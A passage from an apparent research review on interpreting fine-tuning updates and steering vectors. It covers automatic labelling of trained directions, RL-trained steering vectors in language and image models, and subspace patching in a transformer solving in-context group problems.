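The update recovered 73 to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning while training less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model contains. It changed 448 matrices, giving one activation per token for each. Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages that produced the strongest values of each activation, then asked a language model to describe what the passages had in common and whether one description fitted them all. By this measure, the trained directions were about as likely to have a single clear meaning as neurons in the original model. They responded more often than neurons did to mathematical symbols and to phrases that organise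 an argument.

The clearest rating went to 22% of the directions, but when Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 activations together, 62% of its features received it. The information was evidently easier to describe as combinations of directions than one direction at a time.

Such labels describe only the reading vector, a. A label like "activates on the word 'Wait'" summarises when a·x is large, but the effect on later layers depends on b. A clear label is therefore evidence that the hidden state carries a recognisable property. It is not evidence that the model used that property before fine-tuning, or that the update affects reasoning through it. Ward and colleagues tried to show an effect by steering with the directions, but their results were inconclusive. They often needed more than 50 times the normal activation to see any change, and the model then tended to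 write "Wait" and backtrack. They suspect that automatic labels often miss what a feature does.

### Steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning

A steering vector adds the same constant whatever the input, so the original weights have to work out the steps of any particular problem. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained only such vectors with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. On standard math benchmarks, the resulting models performed as well as models in which reinforcement learning had changed all the weights. The paper takes this as support for the view that reinforcement learning amplifies skills the model already has.

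The argument is persuasive that the model already had the skills, but less so that it already used the vector's direction for them. Adding a constant vector could activate an existing skill along a direction that the model never uses for that purpose. Researchers often interpret a vector by converting it directly into token scores. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) warns that this ignores what later layers do with the vector, so it also uses patching to trace which later components respond to the trained vectors. This is closer to the evidence needed because it can show whether the vector acts through parts of the network that already did the task.

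Similar results hold for models that generate images. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) froze the image generator SD3.5-M and trained only steering vectors, starting from zero. The vectors improved test results more than ordinary reinforcement learning did, compared with one version rewarded for rendering text correctly and another rewarded for producing images that people prefer. Vectors fitted to imitate models tuned with reinforcement learning also recovered most of the gain. When the models had instead undergone supervised fine-tuning, a LoRA of the same size recovered detectably more than the vectors did. How much training reuses existing directions may therefore depend on whether it rewards the model's own outputs or teaches it from new examples.

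### A subspace that failed on one kind of problem

Support for a trained subspace can also come from results it was not trained to produce. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) studied a small transformer that learned to complete facts such as "ab=c". The letters stand for elements of a group, a mathematical system in which combining any two elements gives another. The letters' meanings change between sequences, so the model has to work out the answer from facts earlier in the same sequence.

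One way to do this is by elimination. In a group, combining x with two different elements never gives the same result, so if "xb=g" has already appeared, the answer to "xy=" can't be g. The model can start with all the letters in the same group and cross off the impossible ones until one is left.

Todd and colleagues trained two 16-dimensional subspaces of the last attention layer's output, one to carry the letters in the group and the other to carry the eliminated letters. Patching the elimination subspace from the source into the base should make the model answer with the letter in the base's group that the source's eliminations leave. The group subspace reached 97.5% accuracy on all kinds of problem, but the elimination subspace levelled off near 75%, even with longer training.

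The identity element, which leaves any element it combines with unchanged, was involved in 99.9% of the failures. Either one of the two sequences ended in a question about the identity, or the predicted answer would have turned the question into one about the identity. When Todd and colleagues excluded these cases, accuracy quickly became almost perfect.

Excluding the cases that fail is more defensible here than it would normally be, because experiments that did not use the subspace found a separate mechanism for identity problems. One attention head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowers the score of the identity, which leaves the correct letter. When Todd and colleagues pushed the model's state on ordinary problems towards its states on identity problems, the model answered with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted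 a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity, the model chose the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time.

The contents of the elimination subspace are further evidence. Although its training rewarded only the final answer, probes on the subspace detected with 77 to 87% accuracy whether a given letter had been eliminated. A subspace that merely forced the desired letter into the output would not need to encode information about the other letters. We also would not expect such a subspace to fail almost exclusively on the problems that the model solves in a different way.
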